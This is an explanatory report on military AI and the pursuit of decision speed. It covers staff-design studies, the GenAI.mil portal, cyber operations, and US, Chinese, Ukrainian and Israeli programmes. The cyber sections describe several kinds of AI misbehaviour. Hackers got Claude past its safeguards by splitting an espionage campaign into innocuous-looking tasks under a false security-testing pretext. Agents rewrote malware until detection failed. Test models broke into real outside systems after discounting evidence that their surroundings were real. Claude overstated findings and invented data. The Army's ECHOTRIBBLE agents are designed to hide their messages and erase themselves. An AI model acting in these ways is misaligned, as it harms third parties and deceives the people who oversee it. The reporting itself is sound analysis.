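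In the Networked Staff, each of the usual staff sections works through its own agent, and the agents pass results to one another. In the Relational Staff, competing groups of agents each produce a complete plan, and a person called a "switcher", probably the commander, chooses between them. In the Adaptive Staff, a few officers work with a planning agent while other agents keep checking its drafts against supplies, readiness and enemy movements. An Adaptive Staff might therefore discover a brigade's fuel shortage while still drafting the attack.

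To compare the designs, the researchers collected more than 200 texts, including American and Chinese military doctrine, on Scale AI's Donovan platform. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude used these texts to describe each design's strengths and weaknesses and to assess how it would fare against three Chinese campaigns: a blockade, a wave of precision strikes and a landing. The models then gave each design 90 scores. In three workshops in winter 2024, groups of about ten experienced officers discussed what the models had written.

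| Staff design | Blockade | Strikes | Landing | Reported average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Networked | 3.37 | 4.10 | 3.30 | 3.59 |
| Relational | 3.60 | 3.50 | 4.60 | 3.90 |
| Adaptive | 4.07 | 4.40 | 4.23 | 4.39 |

Jensen and Strohmeyer recommend starting with the Adaptive Staff. The study gives its average score as 4.39, which seems to be an error, since its three scores average 4.23. The other two averages and the overall ranking are correct. The Relational Staff did better against a landing, though the study's summary suggests that the Adaptive Staff won every scenario.

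The more serious problem is that the models never scored the existing staff, and nobody timed any staff at work. The study therefore has no measurements to support its finding that smaller staffs "consistently generated more viable options faster than larger legacy organizations". Its statistical tests show only that the three models gave the designs different scores and did so fairly consistently. The 90 scores came from just three models, so they are not independent opinions, and the models had helped to describe the designs they rated.

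*Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* calls its results "only illustrative". Its main recommendation is a series of wargames that test different staffs against the same threats, which would produce the missing evidence. Jensen, Strohmeyer and their sponsors have an interest in the outcome. The original CSIS page lists the Pentagon's AI office as the funder and Strohmeyer as an employee of Scale AI, which leads Thunderforge.

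The study also gives a good argument against its own proposal. Officers learn a great deal by making a plan, even when the plan proves useless. If a bridge collapses, a staff that spent two days arguing about the river crossing can draw on its reasons for rejecting the other routes, while a staff that received the plan from an agent in ten minutes may have to start again.

### GenAI.mil and Enterprise Agents

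Most Pentagon staff who use AI use GenAI.mil rather than Thunderforge. The portal opened in December 2025 and gives service members, civilians and contractors access to commercial models. It began with Google's Gemini and added ChatGPT and Grok in August 2026. James Mazol, the research official, said in September that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million people had used it, about half a million of them nearly every day, according to *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (Harper, 2026). The same week, the Pentagon's top AI officer gave a higher figure for a single week, according to *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026). A weekly count cannot exceed the total number of people who have ever used the portal, so the two officials must have used different dates or definitions.

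Staff can also build agents on the portal. In the five weeks or less to mid-April, they built more than 103,000 agents and ran them in 1.1 million sessions, an official told Breaking Defense (2026). A session is one person using one agent once. At 180,000 sessions a week, the average agent ran less than twice a week. A few popular agents probably accounted for much of this use, so many others must have gone unused.

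Enterprise Agents, a separate project in the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy, is meant to give offices a standard way to build and deploy agents securely for administrative work. Individual staff made the 103,000 agents while experimenting with Agent Designer, so that count does not measure the progress of Enterprise Agents. In September, Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said the department was still working out how to integrate agents and map the work they would do.

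GenAI.mil's user counts are evidence that people find the portal convenient, but not that a brigade gets its fuel sooner. The Next Web's *The Pentagon’s AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, gave writing a job description as an example of what people do with it, and described the effort as catching up with what is "basic in the commercial world". The agents work on a network for sensitive but unclassified information, which rules out most war plans, although Mazol said that the department would extend the models to secret and top-secret networks. The Department of War has claimed that GenAI.mil cut many tasks "from months to days", but it didn't list the tasks.

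Some of the time saved may also make up for lost staff. An official named Glassman told DefenseScoop (2026) that the Pentagon had lost "some really, really good people" through its resignation programme, and presented GenAI.mil as part of the response to that loss. If five people with agents do the work that eight did before, the platform has been useful, but the office is no faster.

A better measure would compare how often similar units with and without agents run short of fuel, how long their deliveries take and how many of their orders contain mistakes. Nichols (2026), in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, argues that commanders should qualify agents for particular missions, as they do with troops. He points to test results in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved a 30-hour robotics task six times out of six, yet failed twice at a ten-second task that a model three years older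 had solved. An agent that writes excellent reports could therefore still be bad at forecasting fuel needs, so its unit would have to test it on that task separately.

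## How are agents changing cyber operations?

No software could shorten the eight hours of loading, driving and pumping in the brigade fuel example. Cyber operations have few physical delays like these. Hackers and the people who defend networks do nearly all their work on computers, so an agent can take on much of it, and a state with one good agent can run a thousand copies. Spies and criminals already use agents in real break-ins. Defenders use them too, but they also have to repair software that other people depend on, and much of that work still goes at a human pace.

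### The stages of attack and defence

Suppose a government wants the plans of a rival's naval radar. Its hackers might choose a company that makes one of the parts and survey its internet-connected computers. They look for a weakness, such as a flaw in a program or an employee who might give up a password. Once inside, they move from machine to machine until they find the plans, copy them, and often leave themselves a way back in. Saboteurs work in much the same way but disable or delete something at the end.

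The company's security staff, meanwhile, watch records of activity on the network. If a computer in the accounts office starts requesting engineering files at 3 a.m., they have to work out whether the user is an intruder or someone working late, then decide whether to disconnect the computer. They also try to find and fix flaws in their software before an attacker finds them.

Most of these steps consist of reading text, running a program and using the result to choose the next step, which is how an agent works. The results often arrive within seconds, and an attacker loses almost nothing from a failed attempt, such as a failed login, unless it sets off an alarm. Attackers still sometimes have to wait, for instance when the plans are on an air-gapped computer, which has no connection to other networks.

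### Espionage with Claude

The most detailed public account of a state-linked group using agents is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). In September 2025 the company detected hackers using Claude Code, its programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group and confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

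The hackers had built a framework that split each operation into small tasks and handed them to several copies of Claude. Each task looked legitimate by itself, and the hackers claimed to work for security firms that were testing their clients' defences. Their tools were mostly ordinary open-source programs, but the software that coordinated them was new.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. People chose the targets and gave approval at a few points, such as before the first attack on a system and before the final theft of data. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness and preparing to use it, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result. In another, Claude spent two to six hours copying and sorting a database, and a person's part took five to twenty minutes.

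In both examples, human review took only about 3 to 5 percent of the time. If someone was at the keyboard whenever a request arrived, skipping the reviews would have saved the hackers very little time. Their speed came from cheap labour working in parallel, and very little of it came from faster decisions. That could change as models improve. If an agent did the one-hour job in six minutes, a two-minute review would take a quarter of the total time, and the hackers would have more reason to skip it.

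Some security specialists doubted that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*. Anthropic inferred the figure from the pace and volume of requests and did not publish the calculation. The company could see only what passed through Claude, so the figure would be too high if the hackers also did work elsewhere. The figure also doesn't measure how important each task was. Choosing the target, for example, takes little time but determines the purpose of the other work.

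Claude also overstated its findings and sometimes invented data. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as discoveries. The hackers had to check its claims, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. A false report mostly wastes a spy's time, but it is worse for a saboteur, whose agent might be wrong about which machine it has reached.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers activity from December 2025 to August 2026, found the same method in use among every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. One group, which Anthropic links to the Russian espionage group Midnight Blizzard, targeted more than 20 organisations, many of them connected to Ukraine or to military drones. Its agents monitored whether security products recognised its malicious software, and if any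 did, rewrote the software until they no longer did. Defenders used to slow attackers down by learning to recognise their tools, but Anthropic warns that a capable attacker may now, "at least in theory", replace those tools faster than defenders can respond.

In a criminal case from the same report, the intruders used one stolen developer credential to take full control of the victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours, so security staff who read the night's alerts at nine in the morning would have been too late to stop them.

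### Defence by agent

Cyber defense is the best case for machine speed in military work, and the US Army is pursuing it. AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, reports that the Army invited 14 companies to the Pentagon and asked how it should respond if an adversary launched thousands of autonomous cyber attacks at once. One result was Project Griffin, whose agents are meant to read data from the Army's many network sensors and take defensive action automatically, according to DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs* (2026). Harper's *Army taps AWS and WWT to boost AI-enabled cybersecurity initiative* (2026) reports that more than 100 companies submitted proposals and that the Army chose Amazon Web Services and the technology firm World Wide Technology in October.

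An agent that wrongly disconnects a computer may stop a supply office from working for an afternoon, but someone can reconnect the machine. That makes automatic action easier to accept in cyber defense than in a missile battery. But agents also give adversaries a new target. An Army official told DefenseScoop that if adversaries attacked vulnerable agents, "now we're exposed." An agent with permission to disconnect computers would be especially useful to an intruder who gained control of it.

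Army Cyber Command, which runs the Army's defensive and offensive cyber operations, also has a small unit called Task Force Lexington that builds agents for particular jobs. It has mapped out a whole Cyber Protection Team made of agents, according to DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026). DVIDS's *Speed as a Weapon*, from the American military's media service, quotes a Cyber Command official who said that NimbusAI, one of the new tools for human analysts, "empowers one analyst to act as many". Like most of the better-supported claims for Maven, this is a claim about saving labour.

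The best measurements of AI in cyber defence come from the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, for systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. For the final in 2025, the organisers planted 63 flaws in real open-source programs. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the seven finalists together found 54 of the planted flaws (86 percent) and repaired 43. In the semifinal a year earlier, teams had found 37 percent. The finalists also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, and produced repairs for 11 of them. The systems took 45 minutes on average to submit a repair, and each task cost about $152.

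Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) analysed the final in *SoK* and found several reasons for caution. Fuzzing, a standard technique that feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs until something breaks, could find 34 of the 63 flaws without a language model. The AI systems found 22 that fuzzing missed. But the second- and third-place systems stopped working partway through, and the winner, Team Atlanta, gained much of its lead because its system kept running.

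The repairs were less reliable than the discoveries. Zhang and colleagues gave two simple agents, both using a Claude model from early 2025, evidence of each flaw and asked them to fix it. They then checked by hand the repairs that had passed every automatic test, and found that 20 of one agent's 53 and 26 of the other's 57 were wrong. One repair stopped a crash in an image program but gave the edges of pictures the wrong colours. Newer models presumably do better, but if even a tenth of the repairs are wrong and the tests don't catch them, someone has to review every repair.

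### Finding flaws faster than people can repair them

Suppose that volunteers who maintain a widely used program can check and release ten repairs a week, and people report eight flaws a week. They keep up. If agents raise the number of reports to 100 a week, the backlog grows by 90 a week, and after ten weeks there are 900 known flaws in the program. An attacker with similar agents can probably find many of the same ones. (The numbers are invented.)

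Once a repair is released, every organisation that uses the program still has to install it. Attackers can also learn from the repair where the flaw was. If their agents can work out an attack in a day and a hospital takes a month to install updates, the hospital is in more danger for most of that month than it was before the release. Installing updates sooner would help the hospital much more than having an agent write the repair in 45 minutes.

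The figures for 2026 show this bottleneck fairly clearly. By the middle of the year, Project Glasswing, Anthropic's effort to find flaws in other people's software with its models, had reported more than 23,000 findings. Only 126 had led to entries in the public catalogue of flaws, according to the security firm VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026). Some of the rest may have been duplicates, false alarms, or flaws still under private discussion. In November, Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* gave VulnCheck's count of Anthropic's public ledger, which listed 217 flaws as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to maintainers. About 4 percent had been fixed, though maintainers need time to act on recent reports.

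So far, attackers do not seem to have gained much from the many flaws found with AI. Of 1,061 flaws credited to AI-assisted discovery in the first half of 2026, VulnCheck found evidence that attackers had used 14, or 1.3 percent. The rate for flaws in general was about the same. VulnCheck counted 495 newly exploited flaws in those six months, equal to 1.4 percent of all flaws published, compared with 1.9 percent a year before. VulnCheck's analyst Garrity told Infosecurity Magazine that advanced models are for now more likely to help defenders (*Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*).

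He may be right, but the 1.3 percent figure is weak support. People who report a flaw can credit an AI tool, but spies who find one that way keep it secret, so the 1,061 excludes their discoveries. The percentage can also fall while the number of attacks holds steady or rises, if the number of published flaws grows quickly, as it has. By mid-November the total for 2026 had passed 100,000, more than twice that of 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*.

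Evidence on whether attackers are getting faster is mixed. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the median time between a flaw's publication and the first known attack using it fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. But according to VulnCheck, attackers used about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, almost the same number as in 2024 and 2025. That number should have risen if agents had made attackers much faster in general.

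Whether speed favours attack or defence probably depends on the system being defended. A cloud company has the source code of its own services, can run agents on it for weeks before release, and can update every server in a night, so it should gain from agents. A navy can't restart a ship's control system whenever a patch comes out, and a hospital may own a scanner whose maker has gone out of business. Faster discovery of vulnerabilities leaves them worse off unless they can isolate or replace the equipment.

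### ECHOTRIBBLE

Both the espionage group and the Army's defensive teams kept people in their operations. The Army also wants agents that would attack with very little human contact. ECHOTRIBBLE is an Army Cyber Command programme for agents that travel through an enemy's networks, find a target and "neutralize" it, which could mean disabling it temporarily or completely, or deleting it. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) describes documents that the command gave to possible contractors, including one in which the programme is described as "primarily focused" on offensive missions.

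ECHOTRIBBLE's design resembles a computer worm, a program that copies itself from one machine to the next. *US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an example from public slides in which the software, once on a laptop, scans the network for more devices and builds a version of itself for each type, from an iPad to a Windows PC. The agents would report back as little as possible, hide the messages they did send, and erase themselves when finished, according to Bot Mutiny's *Army Cyber Command Plans ECHOTRIBBLE Autonomous AI Agents to "Neutralize" Targets* (2026), a summary of Biddle's article. The Army could set "predefined triggers" for what and where to attack.

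The Army's event page says the tool "must operate with minimal human oversight". The main reason is probably the difficulty of communicating with the agent, rather than speed. An agent on an air-gapped network has no way to ask permission, and on any other network each message home might reveal it. Operators would therefore have a reason to leave humans out of the loop even in an operation that lasted months. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons would not prevent this, since it excludes cyber capabilities.

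ECHOTRIBBLE is still at an early stage. The Army received 65 proposals and picked one on 8 October 2026, without naming the company. Its slides planned roughly six months of work before a prototype in about late November (23 November), which looks optimistic because the Army made its choice less than seven weeks before that date. The documents are good evidence of what the Army wants, but they don't show that anyone can build it.

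### Agents outside their intended targets

Attackers rarely work from their own computers. They may take over machines that belong to a school or a law firm and send commands through them, so an agent that traces an attack can end up in the school's or law firm's network instead of the attacker's. Hyrum Anderson, who runs an AI security firm, asked whether an ECHOTRIBBLE agent would go through an American water utility "because that's where the adversary has staged its command and control", and take the utility down too. Bot Mutiny also cites William Marcellino of the RAND Corporation, who said that current models lack the deep knowledge of the world that a soldier uses to recognize when an action is a bad idea.

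Marcellino's explanation is debatable, since the newest models know a great deal about water utilities. Events in 2026 suggest a different weakness. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* described four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests of their hacking skills. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the internet. The models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and carried on, which Anthropic judged reckless.

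Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI*. Bot Mutiny repeats The Intercept's list of further incidents, including break-ins at the AI company Hugging Face and on Australian government computers. The Intercept said nobody had told the agents in its list to attack anything.

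A military agent might mistake a neutral hospital's computers for the enemy's, much as Anthropic's models mistook real computers for fake ones. Anthropic could reconstruct what its models had done, but an agent that hides its traffic and erases itself would leave much less to examine. The Army might first hear of the mistake from the victim, who might take it for a deliberate attack and retaliate. Worms have spread beyond their targets without any AI, as when Russia's 2017 NotPetya attack on Ukraine reached companies around the world. An agent could choose its next machine more carefully than NotPetya did, but it could also get past obstacles that would have stopped a simpler program.

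Biddle quotes David Krueger, a machine-learning professor at the University of Montreal, who called it "incredibly dangerous" to give autonomous systems a mandate to neutralise threats. Krueger founded an organisation that campaigns for a moratorium on AI development, so his opposition is no surprise. The Army did not answer The Intercept's questions about how it would prevent accidental damage.

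A week earlier, however, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads Army Cyber Command, had described how the command controls its other agents. The task force trains them, runs them in a sandbox (an isolated practice network), and only later lets them onto the Army's own network, where people check their work. He said none had "strayed to this point", according to DefenseScoop. In August he had said humans were still responsible for all risk, as DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’* reported.

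Such testing surely reduces the danger. It lets people catch many faults before they do serious damage, and an agent with a narrow job has fewer ways to do harm. But the AI companies' incidents happened during tests, in environments that were supposed to be closed, so a sandbox is safe only if its connections to other systems are secure. The Army can also enforce limits on its own network without trusting the agent, for example by blocking all traffic to outside addresses. It can't do that on an enemy's network, where ECHOTRIBBLE's safety would depend much more on limits built into the agent itself.

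Developers can also restrict who can use their most capable models. Anthropic found malicious cyber activity on its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models but none on Fable and Mythos, which have extra safeguards. This is some evidence that the restrictions work, although Anthropic can report only what it detects, and some of the criminals had used stolen access keys. Restrictions are less effective against a government with its own models or an authorised contract, and they don't correct a model that misjudges where it is.

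Eubank's approach also depends on how long the limits last. He said that the command bases its guardrails on what human operators have learned, and then asks how to "incrementally reduce the guardrails over time". Reducing them is sensible if an agent has performed well in the same kind of work, but a year of good performance on the Army's own network would be poor evidence of how it would behave on someone else's.

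## Which states are organising their forces around speed?

The United States and China have both made speed an official aim of their military AI programmes. The American effort is easier to check because the Pentagon publishes its orders and much of its budget. Evidence about China consists mostly of newspaper articles, purchase requests and companies' sales claims. Ukraine, Russia and Israel have used AI heavily in war, but often for purposes other than faster decisions.

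### The American AI strategy

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set out American policy in a memo that the Department of War (2026) issued as its AI strategy. He called military AI a race and concluded that "speed wins".

He mostly meant speed of adoption. He told officials to "weaponize learning speed" and to track cycle times and adoption rates. He also gave the Pentagon's AI office a standing order to give troops the latest commercial models within 30 days of public release. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (alignment is how well an AI system's behaviour matches what people intend), but he gave no estimate of either risk. His claim is much easier to accept for a chatbot that drafts job descriptions than for software that ranks targets.

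Of the seven projects Hegseth ordered, Agent Network has the most to do with decision speed. Swarm Forge brings together elite units and technology companies to try new ways of fighting with and against AI, and Ender's Foundry is meant to improve simulations. Open Arsenal would turn technical intelligence, such as what analysts learn from a captured missile, into weapons "in hours not years". That is conceivable for a software update that helps a radar recognise the missile, but not for anything built in a factory. GenAI.mil and Enterprise Agents bring AI to the department's staff and offices. Project Grant is supposed to change deterrence from static postures to "dynamic pressure with interpretable results", a description too vague to show what the project would do.

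Hegseth also created a monthly Barrier Removal Board, which can waive any requirement that does not come from a statute. His list of "blockers" includes testing and certification. Suppose a company releases a new model, and testers want six weeks to check whether the port-watching agent still notices silent ships on that model. The 30-day deadline would pass before they finished. If only a department rule requires the test, the board could waive it. The board could not waive the operational testing that Congress requires for major weapons programmes, but many AI tools are too small to count as one. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons is also a department policy rather than a statute, but the strategy does not mention it, so it is unclear whether the board could waive the approvals the directive requires.

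The department will decide which AI systems to keep funding mainly by measuring how much people use them and how they affect missions, and it will review the budgets of exercises that make no meaningful use of AI. Use is much easier to count than effects on missions, which probably helps explain why officials often quote user numbers but rarely mention error rates. An office that wants to keep its tool also has a reason to make staff open it every day, whether or not it helps them.

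The Pentagon has kept to at least part of this timetable. Hegseth wanted first demonstrations within six months, and Agent Network launched in June. In March his deputy, Steve Feinberg, moved to make Maven a program of record, which gives it stable funding, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). Every combatant command was already using Maven.

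### Autonomous Warfare Command

Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026 to speed up the adoption of drones and robots. It would have "service-like authorities", which presumably means some of the powers over money, equipment and careers that the Army and Navy have. A team called Project Agincourt is spending a year preparing the command under Owen West, a former Marine and energy trader, and Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL, as Vincent (2026) reported in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee had put a similar four-star command for robot warfare into its version of the annual defence bill, according to Novelly (2026) in *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*.

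West and Strasiser set their near-term deadlines in a one-page memo on 30 November, described in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The team had until 4 December to send guidance to the forces and tell the services to set up careers in robotics. It has until 31 December to discuss the command's powers with Congress, and the Pentagon is to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January. The command should begin limited operations by 1 October 2027. A new combatant command needs legislation, but the memo says that without it the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". Some version of the command could therefore start on time, although a later secretary could withdraw any powers that were only delegated.

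The command's approved mission is to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" while "winning the cost exchange", which means destroying expensive weapons with cheap ones. This requires fast production and adaptation rather than fast decisions. Hegseth named the project after the English victory of 1415, in which a smaller army with longbows beat armoured French knights, though Vincent points out that France went on to win the war.

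The budget is also mainly about drones. For fiscal year 2027 the Pentagon asked for $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a little-known office that tests and develops drones, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). That would be about 240 times the $225.9 million the office received the year before. But Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026) reports that only $1 billion of the request is in the regular budget. The other 98 percent depends on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a spending bill by simple majority. The Pentagon sought $350 billion of its total $1.5 trillion request that way, according to DefenseScoop (2026).

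Myers (2026) reported in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command* that the command's start-up money depended on that bill, whose passage was in doubt by October. If the bill fails and Congress adds nothing else, the drone office would still get $1 billion, more than four times its previous budget. Congress may well add money. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends about $92 billion above the regular request to fund a list of needs that includes drones and defences against them. The committee wants steady annual increases and doubts that one-time cash will be enough.

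### Intelligentized warfare

Chinese officials describe the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, as modernising in three stages. Mechanization meant advanced machinery, informatization means networks and data, and intelligentization means using AI to analyse the data and help commanders decide. "Intelligentized warfare" is war fought this way. According to *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), the PLA is working on the second and third stages at the same time and wants to use AI to speed up its decisions and make its operations more precise.

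The PLA also plans to win by paralysing its enemy, striking the sensors, communications and headquarters that hold a modern force together. Tempo is relative, so a Chinese commander gains an advantage without deciding any faster if an enemy headquarters loses its satellite link and needs six hours to learn what it used to learn in one.

Faster decisions are also an explicit aim of the PLA. Morris, Gao and Cheng (2026), in *PLA Watch #18*, found several Chinese military articles that tied AI to a quicker OODA loop, and noticed an increase in such writing. Liu, in *Iran war shows ‘strategic value’ of AI for China’s military*, reports that PLA Daily, the military's official newspaper, said in April that the Iran campaign was the first to use AI throughout the cycle from intelligence to assessment, and urged the PLA to adopt AI faster.

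Other Chinese researchers drew a more complicated lesson from the war. Breaking Defense's *What China’s PLA says it is learning from the Iran war* (2026), an opinion piece by a retired American officer, surveys their work. Xu Fangming, of the PLA's Academy of Military Science, wrote of a shift from "human-led linear killing" to kill webs, networks that connect many sensors to many weapons and can reroute information when they lose a part. His colleague Kuang Lasheng argued that American targeting was fast because spies and analysts had spent years collecting the data. By his reasoning, a rival that bought the same software would not get the same speed. He also warned that powerful algorithms achieve little with outdated information, and the old map of the school in Minab fits that warning.

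### What the Chinese military is buying

Probasco and colleagues examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA sent to companies in 2023 and 2024. Officers asked for tools to forecast unrest from news and social media, to fuse data from many sensors, and to recognise targets on land, at sea and in orbit. One request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Most of the targeting requests were for finding, fixing and tracking targets, and a few were for assessing damage.

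Most of the requests had fairly small budgets, and many gave companies only three to six months to deliver. The PLA is apparently trying out many things quickly, much as Hegseth wants the Pentagon to do. The requests show what officers hoped to buy, but not whether the products worked or any unit uses them. They also leave out everything classified.

Language models appear often in newer records. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, found dozens of procurement documents over six months that called for tools built on models from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. These are a tiny share of the notices on the portal, which posts about 25,000 a day, though the PLA would not necessarily advertise its most important projects there. Recorded Future judges in *Artificial Eyes* that the PLA has probably bought generative AI for intelligence work.

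Evidence about agents is thinner and comes largely from people selling them. DataExa, a company in Xiamen, launched a military language model called Tianji in 2023 and a military agent called MilClaw in March 2026. China: Technosphere's *An Analysis of China's First Military LLM* reports that one PLA theatre command uses Tianji to plan the transport of ammunition. It also says that a joint operations centre used the model to cut the chain of threat assessment, target allocation and damage assessment to eight seconds. That figure appears to be DataExa's own. It probably measures computing time, perhaps in a simulation, because few weapons could reach a target and leave visible damage in eight seconds.

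There is better evidence of use in an exercise. *New Products Show China’s Quest to Automate Battle* (Singer and Graham, 2025) reports that the Intelligent Precision Strike System, a product of the state-owned arms maker Norinco, sent out drones in a PLA exercise, modelled the battlefield from their data, tracked targets and devised strike plans. An exercise can show that the parts work together, but not how the system would cope with an enemy that jams the drones or sets out decoys.

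### Chinese doubts about machine decisions

Chinese military writers often warn against letting machines decide. Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, used keywords to count such statements in PLA Daily. Articles that gave the human commander the final decision or the responsibility for it rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. However, articles about AI and command roughly tripled over the same years, so those giving the commander this role grew only a little faster than coverage of the subject. The count also reflects what the military's leaders want to say in public, and officers may act differently in a war.

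Some of the warnings are specific. Cheung and Lau report that PLA researchers found a compact DeepSeek model sometimes assigned targets too aggressively, and noted that the tests used small samples. A PLA Daily article in June 2026 warned that sycophantic AI models, which tell users what they want to hear, could confirm a commander's first idea and ignore the alternatives (Liu, in *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield*). Morris and colleagues report that other writers fear a "Tacitus Trap", in which repeated errors make officers stop trusting the system even when it is right.

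Two professors at China's National Defense University described a harder dilemma in Rong and Hu (2025), *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*. They argued that weapons using artificial general intelligence (AI on a par with humans) lose much of their power to deter if people keep the authority to fire, but that giving up this authority leaves machines to decide who lives and dies. Hu, a former major general, designed the PLA's first large computer wargaming system, so he is hardly sceptical of military computing in general.

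China's defence ministry made a similar point to foreigners in March 2026, when it said AI in war should stay under human control. Morris and colleagues call this hypocritical, because the PLA is pursuing the same capabilities as the Americans, whom the ministry was criticising. The charge is partly fair. But the Pentagon also says commanders make the decisions while it buys software to speed up those decisions, so the two governments' stated positions are closer than their rhetoric suggests.

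Political control makes the Chinese case different. Since January 2026, when investigators took action against two of China's most senior generals, the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA, has had only two members, Xi Jinping and an officer who made his career in party discipline. Probasco and colleagues argue that the PLA sees decision-support systems as a way to make up for weaknesses in its officer corps. Lim doubts that this can work, because frightened officers send false reports. A brigade commander who has watched his superiors disappear might report that his fuel tanks are full when they aren't, and a planning agent would then schedule an attack that the brigade can't finish.

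Lim has no example of false reports misleading a Chinese AI system, so this is a prediction. It has some support in the disciplinary rules that China's military issued at the end of 2025, which warned against "fabricated training results". The danger is limited to software that relies on what officers write. Lim notes that a program that finds submarines from sonar data does not depend on anyone's honesty about readiness.

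The PLA's political officers, or commissars, may also slow decisions. They enforce party loyalty and share authority with the unit's commander, an arrangement that the analyst Larry Wortzel told The Washington Times (2025) "may hinder rapid AI decision making". If both officers have to agree, a recommendation computed in eight seconds can't be acted on until they do. However, the National Bureau of Asian Research's *AI and the PLA’s New Revolution in Military Affairs* suggests that corruption could lead the PLA's leaders to seek AI-enabled command as a way around disloyalty.

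### Ukraine and Russia

Ukraine's main battle-management software is Delta, which puts reports from drones, satellites and troops on a shared map that soldiers can open on a laptop or tablet. The government approved it for the armed forces in February 2023. Like Maven, it saves time largely by getting information to people who would otherwise have to ask for it. Russian troops have used an app called Glaz/Groza to pass coordinates from drone operators to artillery crews.

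Both sides also use drones that can finish an attack after losing their radio link. A Ukrainian pilot might mark an armoured vehicle on the video feed. When jamming or a hill cuts the signal during the drone's descent, software steers it over the last few hundred metres. Because the pilot chose the target, American policy would class such a drone as semi-autonomous.

This kind of autonomy increases the chance of a hit but hardly affects decision speed, since the pilot has already decided. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated in 2025 that autonomous guidance raised the success rate from 10 to 20 percent to about 70 to 80 percent, so that one or two drones could do the work of eight or nine. Her estimate doesn't come from a controlled test, but even a much smaller gain would let a unit move on to its next target sooner. Both armies also fly drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which jammers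 can't block and which leaves the pilot in control until impact. Their popularity suggests that a reliable link mattered more to the armies than having machines decide.

Russia's V2U drone would go further if, as Ukrainian intelligence says, it chooses its own targets. Ukraine has captured wreckage to examine, but the computers and cameras in it are better evidence of what the drone could do than of what its operators allowed it to do.

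### Israel

Israel used two target-recommendation systems in Gaza. Gospel suggested buildings and other structures to attack, and Lavender rated people by how likely they were to be militants. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said in 2023 that analysts used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the new system produced 100 a day. This is one of the largest increases any official has claimed for military AI, but it does not by itself show that the targets were good ones.

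In April 2024 the magazine +972, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, reported that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. Some officers said they spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving an attack, and knew the system was wrong about 10 percent of the time. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were marked by mistake. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute without the military's records, but if the officers' account is accurate, much of the speed came from less checking.

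### NATO and Britain

NATO bought its own version of Maven in 2025, about six months after defining what it needed, which is very quick for the alliance. In August 2026 it announced that the system had reached full operational capability. About 550 people have used it in exercises at the Joint Warfare Centre, according to Military Strategy Magazine's *Strategy and AI, Part I* (2026). NATO has not yet used it in a war. Member governments also have to agree before the alliance acts, and faster information at headquarters does little to shorten their debates.

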